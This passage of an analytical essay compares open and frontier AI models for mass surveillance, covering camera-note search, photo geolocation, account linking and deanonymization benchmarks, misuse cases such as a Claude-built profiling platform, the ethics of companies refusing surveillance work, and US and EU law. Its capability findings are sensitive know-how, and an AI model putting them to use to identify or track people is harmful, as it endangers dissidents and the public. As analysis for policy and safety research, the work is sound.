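This evidence does not show how many police forces or governments use NVIDIA's software. The same design works for warehouses and factories. It accepts models through an OpenAI-compatible interface, so a customer could connect a closed model instead.

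Smaller users can run AI surveillance without a data centre. NVIDIA's *Video Analytics AI Agents* describes a system that runs entirely on a Jetson Orin, a compact computer for use near cameras. It can detect events, answer questions about them and raise alerts. Intel's *VLM recall search* offers shops a page where staff type "person in a blue shirt", choose a time and get matching clips. The shop can include another camera just by adding its name to a settings file.

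In March 2025, Stanley expected that vision-language models would increasingly run locally like this. Stanley welcomed the prospect of big companies not controlling them all, but warned that local users would need limits too. A household could set up a similar system with a small open model on a gaming graphics card. Neither the model's developer nor the neighbours whose front doors were in view would have a record of it.

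## Which surveillance tasks still go better with a frontier model?

Frontier models are clearly better at investigations where the clues are weak, scattered or deliberately hidden. They add much less to describing or searching ordinary footage.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published the most detailed comparison, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, on 10 September 2026. Its intelligence tests cover work that analysts used to do by hand, such as finding out which accounts belong to one person and where that person lives. None of the tests uses surveillance video, so they are better evidence of what an agency could do with its camera notes than of how good those notes would be.

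### Linking accounts

The team generated social media posts by fictional members of protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. Each model had to match the accounts that belonged to the same person, then sort the people into targets of interest, their associates and bystanders. There were 200 tasks: 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard.

The score was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A model that finds every real link but also reports an equal number of false ones has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

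Claude Mythos Preview did best. The open-weight Kimi K3 was about level with the frontier on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where there was more noise and people took more care to keep their accounts separate. The models were closer together at sorting people, and K3 was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

The generated posts contain repetitive and unnatural phrasing, so Anthropic treats the scores as a rough ranking of the models, not as a measure of how they would perform on real accounts. The time saved is easier to believe. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read the 37,000 words in a typical task, while Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

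Simpler sorting needs much less capability. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 review, reports that the open model GPT4All reached an F1 of 0.90 at triaging public material. It describes this as close enough to a closed cloud model's performance for organisations to run the work on their own machines.

### Locating photographs

In the second test, the models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without searching the web or seeing the location tags. The team had removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups.

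| Model | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 has the same median error as Sonnet 5, but it places nearly as many photographs within a kilometre as Opus 5 does. K3 does well when it recognises something in the picture, and worse when it has to guess from several weaker signs.

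The tenfold difference in median error between K3 and Mythos Preview probably exaggerates the gap in their abilities. Median error can rise from tens of kilometres to hundreds when the share of photographs placed in roughly the right area falls from 52% to 48%. The difference of seven percentage points in the share located within 1 km better indicates how much more often the stronger model would give an investigator a usable location.

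One photograph showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 located it correctly using details other than its name. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand, and guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on 4,536 other Flickr photographs, found a much larger gap for small open models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of the photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL managed 3.0% and the 7-billion version 1.7%. The Qwen models date from early 2025, so their age may explain much of the difference.

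Specialised software doesn't fully make up for a weak model. GeoRanker, which looks up similar pictures in a database, placed 25.1% of the photographs within 1 km of where they were taken when the database included other pictures by the same photographers. Without those pictures, it placed only 12.1% that accurately. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such tools partly recognise the photographer instead of the place.

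An agency already knows where its own cameras are, so it doesn't need this skill for their footage. It would need the skill for pictures that people post online, for instance to find out where a person was before a camera recorded them.

### Locating people from what they write

The third test used GeoText, a collection of tweets from 2010 with the sender's location attached. The models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 users and estimated where the user lived. They could search the web, but a filter blocked any search that contained a user's pseudonym or copied a run of words from a post. To check whether the models had memorised the collection, the team gave them 185 pseudonyms without posts. No model could place those users.

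Mythos Preview had the smallest median error, 20.1 km, and Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were within two kilometres of it. Next were Kimi K3 at 26.4 km, the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 31.0 km and Sonnet 5 at 31.3 km. Always guessing New York City gave an error of 727 km. The open models therefore find roughly the right metropolitan area almost as well as the best closed ones, but all of the models usually miss the neighbourhood.

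At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something explicit, such as a street, a student residence or a local venue. Another 17 had revealed their location through dialect, transit lines, sports teams and similar clues. Anthropic thinks the other 23 were mostly lucky guesses.

Anthropic suspects that its restrictions on searching held the best models back, and that the gap might widen if models could build a file on each person over several rounds.

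### When does a stronger model help?

These results fit a simple account of how evidence adds up. Suppose an investigator is looking for one person in a city of a million. Each clue has a likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times more likely the clue is if a given candidate is the right person than if they are not. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the clues = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *Lₙ*.

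A single clue with a likelihood ratio of a million, such as a post that gives a home address, raises the odds from one in a million to about even. Any model that detects the address is good enough for this. Ten weak clues with a ratio of 4 each have about the same combined effect, since 4¹⁰ is slightly over a million. But a model that misses three of the ten gets a combined ratio of only 4⁷, or 16,384, which raises the odds to about 1 to 61.

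A frontier model helps most when the evidence is sufficient but hard to put together. Its advantage shrinks when one clue gives the answer away, or when there is too little evidence for even a perfect model to find the person, as with only three weak clues. A lack of evidence may partly explain the similar scores on GeoText, because most people don't reveal their street in a week of tweets.

Anthropic sells closed models, and it uses these results to argue for safeguards on closed models, more research into the safety of open models and continued limits on China's access to chips. It has a commercial reason to show a large gap between Claude and open models, but also a policy reason to show a small one, because a small gap makes Chinese open models look more dangerous. Even though these interests conflict, they are a reason to look for outside evidence.

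### Identifying anonymous people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, then gave the profiles to an AI agent with web search. The agent identified 226 of the users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

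A second experiment shows that profiles are much easier to match when they share more clues. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them again. With the threshold set so that 90% of the claimed matches were right, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

More reasoning also helped most when the task was hard. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, GPT-5.2 found about 55% of the matches at 90% precision with either low or high reasoning effort. At 99% precision, it found 36% with low effort and 45% with high effort. If a government used this method to claim 100,000 matches, 10,000 would be wrong at 90% precision and 1,000 at 99%.

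The main experiments used closed models, but CAISI later found that the open model GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2. An open model should therefore be able to do most of this work now, although overall ability is only a rough guide to how well a model does a particular task.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) directly compared how well open and closed models identify people from anonymized interviews. It created 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit, removed the direct identifiers, and had 15 configurations of the models try to name each person. The top five scored between 47.0% and 48.3%. Two of them were open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and the others were two Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

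Open models did best even when Wen and Li replaced some true details in the evidence with plausible false ones. On a sample of 143 interviews, Kimi K3 correctly named 97% of people before the change and 57% after it, while Terra named 95% and 46%. This suggests that open models don't always fall behind when evidence is noisy. But Wen and Li did not test any Claude model, so K3 may have been compared with weaker models than in Anthropic's study.

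Web search made up for much of what the models didn't know. Without it, the three open reasoning models identified between 15% and 28% of the people. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models recognised it 91% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page. A government may have a population register or a list of employees to search instead, which would make the search easier.

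The gap was much wider when models had to rely on memory. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) asked models to name the writer of each of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a scientific conference, without search or a list of names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.5% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model tested on this task, got 5.4% right.

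DeepSeek's score doesn't represent all open models, because the Flash version isn't among the strongest. The closed models also differ widely. Success depended largely on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. On Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 identified almost 90% of the users it rated very familiar, regardless of how much reasoning it did. Among users it rated only slightly familiar, maximum reasoning effort raised the share it identified from 8% to 38%.

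A list of possible authors also helped. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its score on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. An agency that can use its own records to narrow down the candidates can therefore use a less capable model.

Some of this work did not need a person even before AI agents. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack that identifies people from anonymous film ratings. With the fewest ratings, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, while an older matching program without a language model identified 56.0%.

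### Long investigations

An investigator who combines camera notes with phone and travel records has to keep track of many intermediate results. The closest general test of this is *LongDS-Bench* (2026), in which an agent writes and runs code to answer a long series of questions about data from fields such as education, geoscience and business. The best model averaged below 50%. The open Kimi K2.6 scored 39.7%, about the same as closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

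On this evidence, no model from the spring of 2026 could run a long investigation without supervision. An analyst could still use one for separate steps and check each result before going on. Frontier models may also help more with building the software than with running it. The consultant in Mali, for example, used Claude as an engineering team for a platform that runs on local models.

### Following someone from camera to camera

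General-purpose models are poor at combining several camera views, whether their weights are open or closed. Shah, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossView*, tested this with questions about four kinds of video, including footage from a large network of surveillance cameras. These are the surveillance results for GPT-5.2 and an 8-billion-parameter open model:

| Question | GPT-5.2 (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
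|---|---|---|
| How many different people or objects appear? | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| In what order did events happen? | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Where are things in relation to each other? | 31.6 | 40.4 |
| What happened before, during or after an event? | 23.3 | 52.1 |
| Which camera shows an activity best? | 34.8 | 38.6 |

The paper's surveillance results don't support its abstract's description of open models as far behind. The small open model did better on four of the five types of question. Counting is the closest to following someone, because the model must recognise the same person in two views. Another small open model, Gemma 3 4B, had the highest counting score, 47.8%.

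Systems that can follow people rely on other software. In *ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), an agent questions a simulated witness and looks for the person the witness saw among 1,273 people recorded by 16 cameras. The agent has a map showing how the cameras connect and how long people take to walk between them. If the witness saw someone in the warehouse and a few minutes later on the second floor, the agent can rule out everyone whose recorded movements don't fit.

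Each solved case earns the fewest turns needed divided by the number the agent took, up to a maximum of one point. An agent that takes four turns when two would have been enough gets half a point. The best average was 0.38 when the witness described a place and 0.59 when they described two sightings at different times. Removing the specialised tools reduced the share of people correctly identified by up to 49.6 percentage points. The agents also started with a database of each person's clothing and other visible features, which a real system would have to extract from the images.

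Vehicle tracking can use a similar division of labour. In *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026), a language model interprets a request such as "the black SUV from camera 6" and passes the work to separate programs that detect vehicles, track them and match them between cameras. An agency could replace the language model with an open-weight one and keep the other programs.

*Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) found that models trained to match people did well on surveillance images but failed badly on pictures from other settings. A stronger language model wouldn't fix a wrong match without seeing the images.

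### Which camera jobs are within reach of open models?

The table combines these results with the earlier tests on surveillance footage. "Sufficient" means good enough for an investigator who checks the results, not for automatic arrests.

| Job | How much a frontier model adds | Have open models reached a sufficient level? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing scenes | Little over small open models, though nobody has tested the best closed ones | Yes, for rough notes |
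| Searching past footage | Little, if the video is still available to check | Yes, for people, vehicles and objects; no, for fine differences between actions |
| Following a vehicle by its number plate | Almost nothing | Yes, with older plate-reading software |
| Following a person by appearance | Little so far, because matching software does most of the work | No, and closed general-purpose models haven't either |
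| Joining records through a plate or a name | Little, because a database can do it | Yes, if the agency has the records |
| Joining records through weak clues | A lot in the hardest cases | Partly: for people who leave many traces |

The last row matters most for political surveillance. An open model can probably connect an ordinary person's posts, workplace and car, because most people don't try to keep them separate. An organiser who uses several accounts and avoids posting personal details is much harder to identify, and frontier models had their clearest lead on such cases in Anthropic's account-linking test. A government with only open models would therefore find it easier to watch the general public than people who expect surveillance and take precautions.

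That lead may not last long. Mythos Preview reached selected customers in April 2026, so with a lag of six to eight months, an open model would match it between October and December. Kimi K3, released in July, did not match it. Moonshot and Z.ai have released newer models since Anthropic's tests, and one of those may already match it. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in early November, so with the same lag, an open equivalent would arrive between May and July 2027. If American chip controls stretch the lag to a year, it would arrive in November 2027, still within the period when Patel expected open models to support full surveillance.

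These dates don't apply to following a person by appearance. The lag is measured from when a closed model can first do a task, and none of the general-purpose models in these tests could do this one reliably. Better matching software could make reliable tracking possible sooner than a better language model would, and a frontier company's refusal would not delay that software.

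## What do refusals by frontier companies still achieve?

A frontier company that refuses surveillance work can still slow it down, expose some of the people doing it and make it harder for a government to treat it as normal. Refusing does little to stop the routine use of AI to write notes on camera footage, because small open-weight models already write usable notes and nobody can withdraw those models after release. Whether the other effects justify refusing depends partly on the old moral question of whether it matters who does something that will happen anyway.

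### The replaceability argument

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but knows that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover thinks this excuse is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

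Applied to surveillance, the argument is that if a company refuses a contract and the police run an open model instead, the police watch the same people just as closely. The company loses the revenue, any say over how the police use the system and the chance to notice abuse. It might have done more good by accepting the contract and attaching conditions.

Something similar happened in Sudan in the early 2000s, when campaigners pressed the Canadian company Talisman to sell its share of an oil venture that was helping the government pay for a civil war. An Indian company bought the share, the government kept receiving oil revenue, and the new owner was less open to pressure over human rights.

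The argument works only if a substitute exists, the user knows about it, it does the job well enough, and it is easy to switch to. All four conditions hold for a national government that wants to search old footage for a white van. If the government wants to identify an organiser who hides behind several accounts, the open models tested so far may not be good enough. A small police force might have nobody who can set up a model, though it could buy a finished product.

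A rough formula shows how these conditions combine. Let *q* be the chance that the user switches to a substitute, *s* the share of the work that the substitute can do, and *d* the time it takes to get the substitute running, out of a total period *T*. On average, the refusal prevents this share of the surveillance:

1 − *q* × *s* × (1 − *d*/*T*).

If a user is 95% likely to switch to a substitute that can do 90% of the work, and switching takes six months out of four years, the refusal still prevents about 25% of the surveillance over that period. If a rival company offers the same service the next day, the refusal prevents almost nothing.

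The formula treats all surveillance as equally harmful. But the tenth of the work that the substitute can't do might include finding the dissidents who have hidden most carefully, and preventing that could matter more than preventing the other nine tenths.

### Compared with what?

The formula is closely related to marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined left out part of this analysis.

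In early 2024, they judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt a model to a particular person and run it on a laptop or even a phone. They judged that open models added little risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. Models have become much better at hacking since then.

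Camera notes seem closer to the fake images than to software flaws, which software companies can find and repair themselves. Someone walking down a street has hardly any defence against a searchable record of the walk. People used to be protected because no agency had enough staff to watch everything, but cheap models remove that limit.

How much a frontier model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A model that describes footage in plain language adds a great deal to the technology of 2023 but little to what anyone can download in December 2026.

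Small contributions can still add up to a large change. If ten releases each cut the cost of watching a city by 30%, each developer can truthfully say that its model made a modest difference, but together the ten releases cut the cost by 97%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing.

Small differences also matter when they apply to many people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. If a frontier model found the right person in two more of every hundred searches, a state running a million searches would find 20,000 more people.

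The comparison becomes circular when companies use one another as the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, found that some companies' safety policies already let them weaken their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. It warns that one such release could lead many companies to lower their standards at once, and notes that a company can easily misjudge what a competitor's model can do.

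Suppose a government asks three companies for help, and each is independently 80% likely to agree. The chance that at least one agrees is 99.2%. If one company commits to refusing, the chance falls only to 96%, so its refusal seems almost pointless. But if all three reject that reasoning and refuse, the chance is zero. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that marginal risk has become an accepted way to justify unacceptable risks.

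This objection is strong against a company that points to its competitors, which can still refuse, but much weaker against one that points to an open model already on thousands of hard drives, which no one can withdraw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because users can retrain the model later.

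### Time, quality and skilled labour

A refusal disrupts a surveillance project most while it is still being built. When Anthropic banned the consultant behind Mali's phone surveillance platform, it ended Claude's help with the design but could not affect the finished system. Anthropic intervened at an earlier stage in another case. In June 2026, it banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform sorted people into groups such as military, clerical and diaspora, mapped their locations, and wrote briefings in Arabic. Anthropic linked it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The project was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages against real people.

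But a builder with money, such as a national government, can replace the lost help by hiring engineers who use open models to write code. If those models are six to eight months behind the frontier, engineers who lose Claude can still get roughly the help that a frontier model offered six to eight months ago. This is a nuisance for a rich state and a bigger problem for an intelligence service that depends on one consultant. Refusals therefore do the most harm to users with little money and few engineers, a group that doesn't include the US government.

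A rich state may not need an open model. The Pentagon replaced Claude mainly by buying from other companies. Even before Anthropic publicly refused, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle to the government's terms, according to Transformer. The time open models take to catch up would determine how long refusals delay a state only if every leading company refused.

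If all the frontier companies refused, police could be left with a worse system for their hardest investigations for months. That helps the people whom a weaker model fails to identify, but it could hurt others. If a weaker model makes more false matches and officers act on them, the police will question more innocent people. A government that punishes people on weak evidence might do more damage with a poor model than with a good one.

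### Detecting and exposing misuse

A company that hosts its model can investigate suspicious accounts and warn others about them. Anthropic shared technical details from its surveillance cases with other companies and, where appropriate, with the authorities. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya.

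Publishing the cases also helps outsiders. In 2023, journalists at Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product, based on a company brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic's investigation gave independent evidence that S2T was building something very similar. The people such a system would target can use this information to take precautions, and other governments can use it to decide whether to keep doing business with the vendor.

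Every ban gives surveillance operators a reason to move to a model that nobody else can monitor. Some have already done so, according to Axios. A company could avoid this by watching a suspicious account for longer before closing it, but it would be helping with the surveillance in the meantime. If the account profiled ten dissidents a day, a month of watching would mean about 300 more profiles.

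Hosting doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice abuse, either. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, and a single request often doesn't reveal its purpose. In Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak of OpenAI gives the example of an AI system that carries out tax audits. Each audit might look proper from the information the model receives, which wouldn't show that officials chose the taxpayer for political reasons. A human auditor might work that out from the news.

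Barak thinks OpenAI's deal should be judged by whether its safeguards and monitoring work, and proposes that companies measure and report the risk of mass surveillance as they do the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. This would make a company's claims easier to check, though much of the work is classified. But such monitoring covers only the company's own models, so an agency that runs an open model would need an outside inspector to monitor its use.

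### Setting a norm

Dwarkesh Patel values Anthropic's refusal mainly because it helps establish a norm that the government shouldn't use AI for mass surveillance. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he compares this to the norm against using nuclear weapons, which took hold after the Second World War even though the weapons remained available.

Glover's idea of a spiral helps explain how one refusal could make the next easier. If people see others supporting a small party, they are more likely to think it can win and to vote for it, which attracts more voters. Glover thinks most people's refusals get little attention, but that a famous person such as Bertrand Russell could have a large effect. Anthropic was the first frontier company on the Pentagon's classified networks, so its refusal had a better chance of being noticed than one by a small camera vendor.

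Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's refusal influenced OpenAI, which replaced it. OpenAI said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, and its published questions and answers about the deal included one on Anthropic's arguments. A few days later, OpenAI and the department added the clause on purchased data. OpenAI might have asked for these terms anyway, but the dispute brought its contract a level of scrutiny that Barak welcomed. If the terms restrain the department at all, Anthropic's refusal may have reduced surveillance even though the department found another supplier.

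But a norm depends on others following it, and xAI had already accepted the government's terms. Spirals can also run downwards. Other companies saw from the administration's treatment of Anthropic that they could lose much more than one contract by refusing, which may make the next refusal less likely. Glover admits that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow.

If Anthropic's stand makes the public trust AI more, competitors that don't refuse benefit from that trust while also taking the government's money. Glover sees little wrong with leaving a job to others if this doesn't make their work harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), the notes for an ethics course, replies that someone who cares about fairness will still think it wrong. Leaving refusal to others probably does make it harder for them, since a company is easier to punish when it is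 the only one refusing.

Public opinion offers some support for the norm. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, but 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference. Many people therefore seem to accept a version of the replaceability argument about their own choices. A company that visibly gives up money might persuade some of them that surveillance isn't inevitable, though no one seems to have measured this effect.

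Norms also do little to stop secret surveillance. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a secret interpretation of a law that allowed it to obtain "relevant" records. Officials who run such programs don't call them mass surveillance, so a norm against mass surveillance needs a legal definition of the term and someone with the power to check that the government complies.

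### Declining to take part

A company might want to refuse even if it knew that refusing would change nothing. Barak wrote in Windows on Theory that AI companies should ideally put other work ahead of weapons and spying, and hoped that any work on weapons or spying would be done by a company other than OpenAI.

Glover calls this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer, who argued in his Nobel lecture that even if lies rule the world, an honest person should not help them do so. Glover objects that people who follow the principle may avoid doing wrong themselves but leave others worse off. In a case devised by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses for the sake of personal integrity values it too highly, since nineteen more people die.

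That objection is much weaker when the outcome is the same either way. If the police will take identical notes with an open model, a company's refusal leaves the people on camera no worse off. A strict consequentialist, who judges an action only by its results, would have no reason to praise the refusal but could not say it harmed anyone. The objection becomes stronger again if the replacement is worse, for example because nobody monitors it or it makes more false matches.

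Williams's second case, in *Against Utilitarianism*, is closer to the position of an AI company. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. He opposes chemical and biological weapons, but a laboratory that researches them offers him a job. If he turns it down, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams objects to a theory that treats George's convictions as just one more consequence to weigh against the others. He argues that a person's sense of what they can and can't live with is part of who they are, and that someone who treats it as just an unpleasant feeling loses their integrity.

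Glover replies that people don't lose their identity when they overrule a feeling that, on reflection, doesn't fit the rest of what they believe. He adds that moral feelings are hard to tell apart from habit, as with an atheist who still feels guilty about missing church. He also argues that the Solzhenitsyn principle depends on the disputed view that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm.

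Williams (1981), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, answers the charge that people who refuse, like George, care more about their own virtue than about others. He argues that the charge is about motive, so it applies to someone who refuses in order to keep seeing himself as a good person, but not to someone who refuses because of what the weapons would do. He compares this to a man who might act out of great love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image as a great Tristan. A utilitarian who is proud of being impartial can be self-indulgent in the same way.

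A company's motives are usually mixed. Transformer noted at the time that refusing could be good public relations, because mass surveillance has never been popular with Americans. But Anthropic lost government work and had to fight the supply-chain designation in court. Williams suggests that making a large sacrifice counts against the charge of self-indulgence, although a company might have underestimated what it would lose.

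A company may not be able to have integrity in Williams's sense, since it has no feelings and its managers can change. But its employees have consciences, and they would have to build the system. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who doesn't want to spend years helping to watch people has a reason to refuse even if the employer can find someone else.

Many companies contribute to a large surveillance system, so the camera maker, the model developer and the firm that connects the two can each say that their part is small. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls, too little for any villager to notice what that one bandit took. The villagers still go hungry, so Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. This answers the claim that a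 company's part is too small to matter, but not the claim that someone else would have supplied the same part.

Williams also warns that people who object to an act for reasons other than its consequences often look for doubtful consequences to support their objection. If Anthropic's employees think it is wrong to help the government watch its own citizens, they can give that as their reason without having to prove that the refusal reduced surveillance.

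### Should elected governments decide?

There is a serious argument that a company shouldn't have this choice. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that supplies the military could use its position to control policy. Patel gives the example of Elon Musk telling a Democratic administration that he could cancel the military's access to his Starlink satellites if he decided that it was fighting a war without Congress's approval. No military could safely depend on a service with that condition, even though the condition sounds reasonable.

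Some people go further and compare AI with nuclear weapons. Patel quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that the United States would have an incentive to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military.

Patel replies that AI is more like the Industrial Revolution than a single weapon, and free countries didn't let their governments commandeer every factory. An election also doesn't oblige anyone to help a leader violate citizens' rights. The government has little need to coerce Anthropic when it could make a voluntary contract with one of half a dozen competitors.

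If a company is easy to replace, its refusal does less to stop the surveillance, but the government also has a weaker case for forcing it to help. That case is strongest when only one company can do something the country urgently needs, and Patel accepts that a private company should not hold that much power.

Transformer argued that companies had to defend civil liberties because the usual checks on the government were failing. It cited reports that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed Google, Reddit, Meta and Discord for information about users who had criticised the immigration service. But company leaders can change their minds or lose their nerve, so their refusals are a poor long-term substitute for courts and legislatures.

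The guest post in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, took no position on replaceability. Its anonymous writers objected to relying on a promise to obey the law, partly because the Pentagon can change some of the relevant rules itself. They thought OpenAI's red lines could work only if its technical safeguards were allowed to block some lawful uses. They also pointed out that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, which rulers have to take into account. Barak makes a similar point about surveillance, which used to need a large and obedient staff. In East Germany, about 1% of the population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time employees.

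A frontier company's refusal could replace some of the restraint human staff used to provide. If an agency instead uses an open model it has retrained to obey, any restraint has to come from outside the model.

The argument for leaving the decision to elected governments is strongest when a legislature has debated the practice and set limits. It is much weaker when officials are relying on a gap in the law that legislators never considered, and the law on camera surveillance has several such gaps.

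### American law on bought data and public cameras

American law restricts how agencies get data more than how they use it. According to Astral Codex Ten's March 2026 summary, agencies may not deliberately gather Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep those they pick up "incidentally" while spying on foreigners and later search them for a particular American. Data bought from companies is even less protected, since agencies can analyse most of it in bulk. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI system could use such data to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

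This possibility was part of the 2026 dispute. Yank-Jacobs cites reporting in *The Atlantic* that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches.

The main exception covers certain phone location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. The case concerned records the government had demanded, and agencies have argued that it doesn't apply to data they buy. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order, but the Senate didn't pass it.

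Agencies can use camera footage in the same way to get around the limits on direct surveillance. A shop that films its entrance can usually give or sell the footage to the police, so an agency may not need a warrant for feeds that thousands of owners have agreed to share.

Courts have traditionally allowed police to film whatever anyone could see from the street, but they disagree about long-term recording. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that police needed no warrant to film the outside of a man's home for about 18 months.

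In the same year, another appeals court ruled eight to seven against Baltimore's police in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. Planes had photographed most of the city about once a second during the day. Each person was only a dot, but police could follow the dots backwards and forwards in time and combine them with footage from the ground. The court held that searching these images without a warrant was unconstitutional because they could reveal so much about people's movements.

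A searchable log of notes from thousands of cameras might raise the same problem as Baltimore's surveillance planes. The log would miss what happens between cameras, which the planes could see, but it would describe people's clothes and vehicles, while the planes' images showed people only as dots. The Baltimore ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and a log that covers a few streets might not reveal enough for the same reasoning to apply.

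### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these uses directly. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Police may still use it to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority must then approve each one. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

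The Act also bans building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Its exemption for open-source AI doesn't cover banned or high-risk systems, so a police force can't avoid the rules by downloading a model.

Identifying people from recorded footage is legal but counts as high-risk. The Act requires police to get approval within 48 hours for most such searches and forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 16-month postponement is at least twice the six to eight months by which open models trail the frontier.

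The biggest gap for camera note-taking is in the definition of biometric identification. It covers systems that compare a face or a way of walking with a database, but not notes such as "person in a red jacket, carrying a box", so police can write and search such notes without breaking the ban. They could then follow the person to a car and look up its number plate.

The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes, which puts many intelligence services outside its scope. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities, so a police force may face a smaller penalty than a company would for the same violation.

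### Access to cameras and the life of the record

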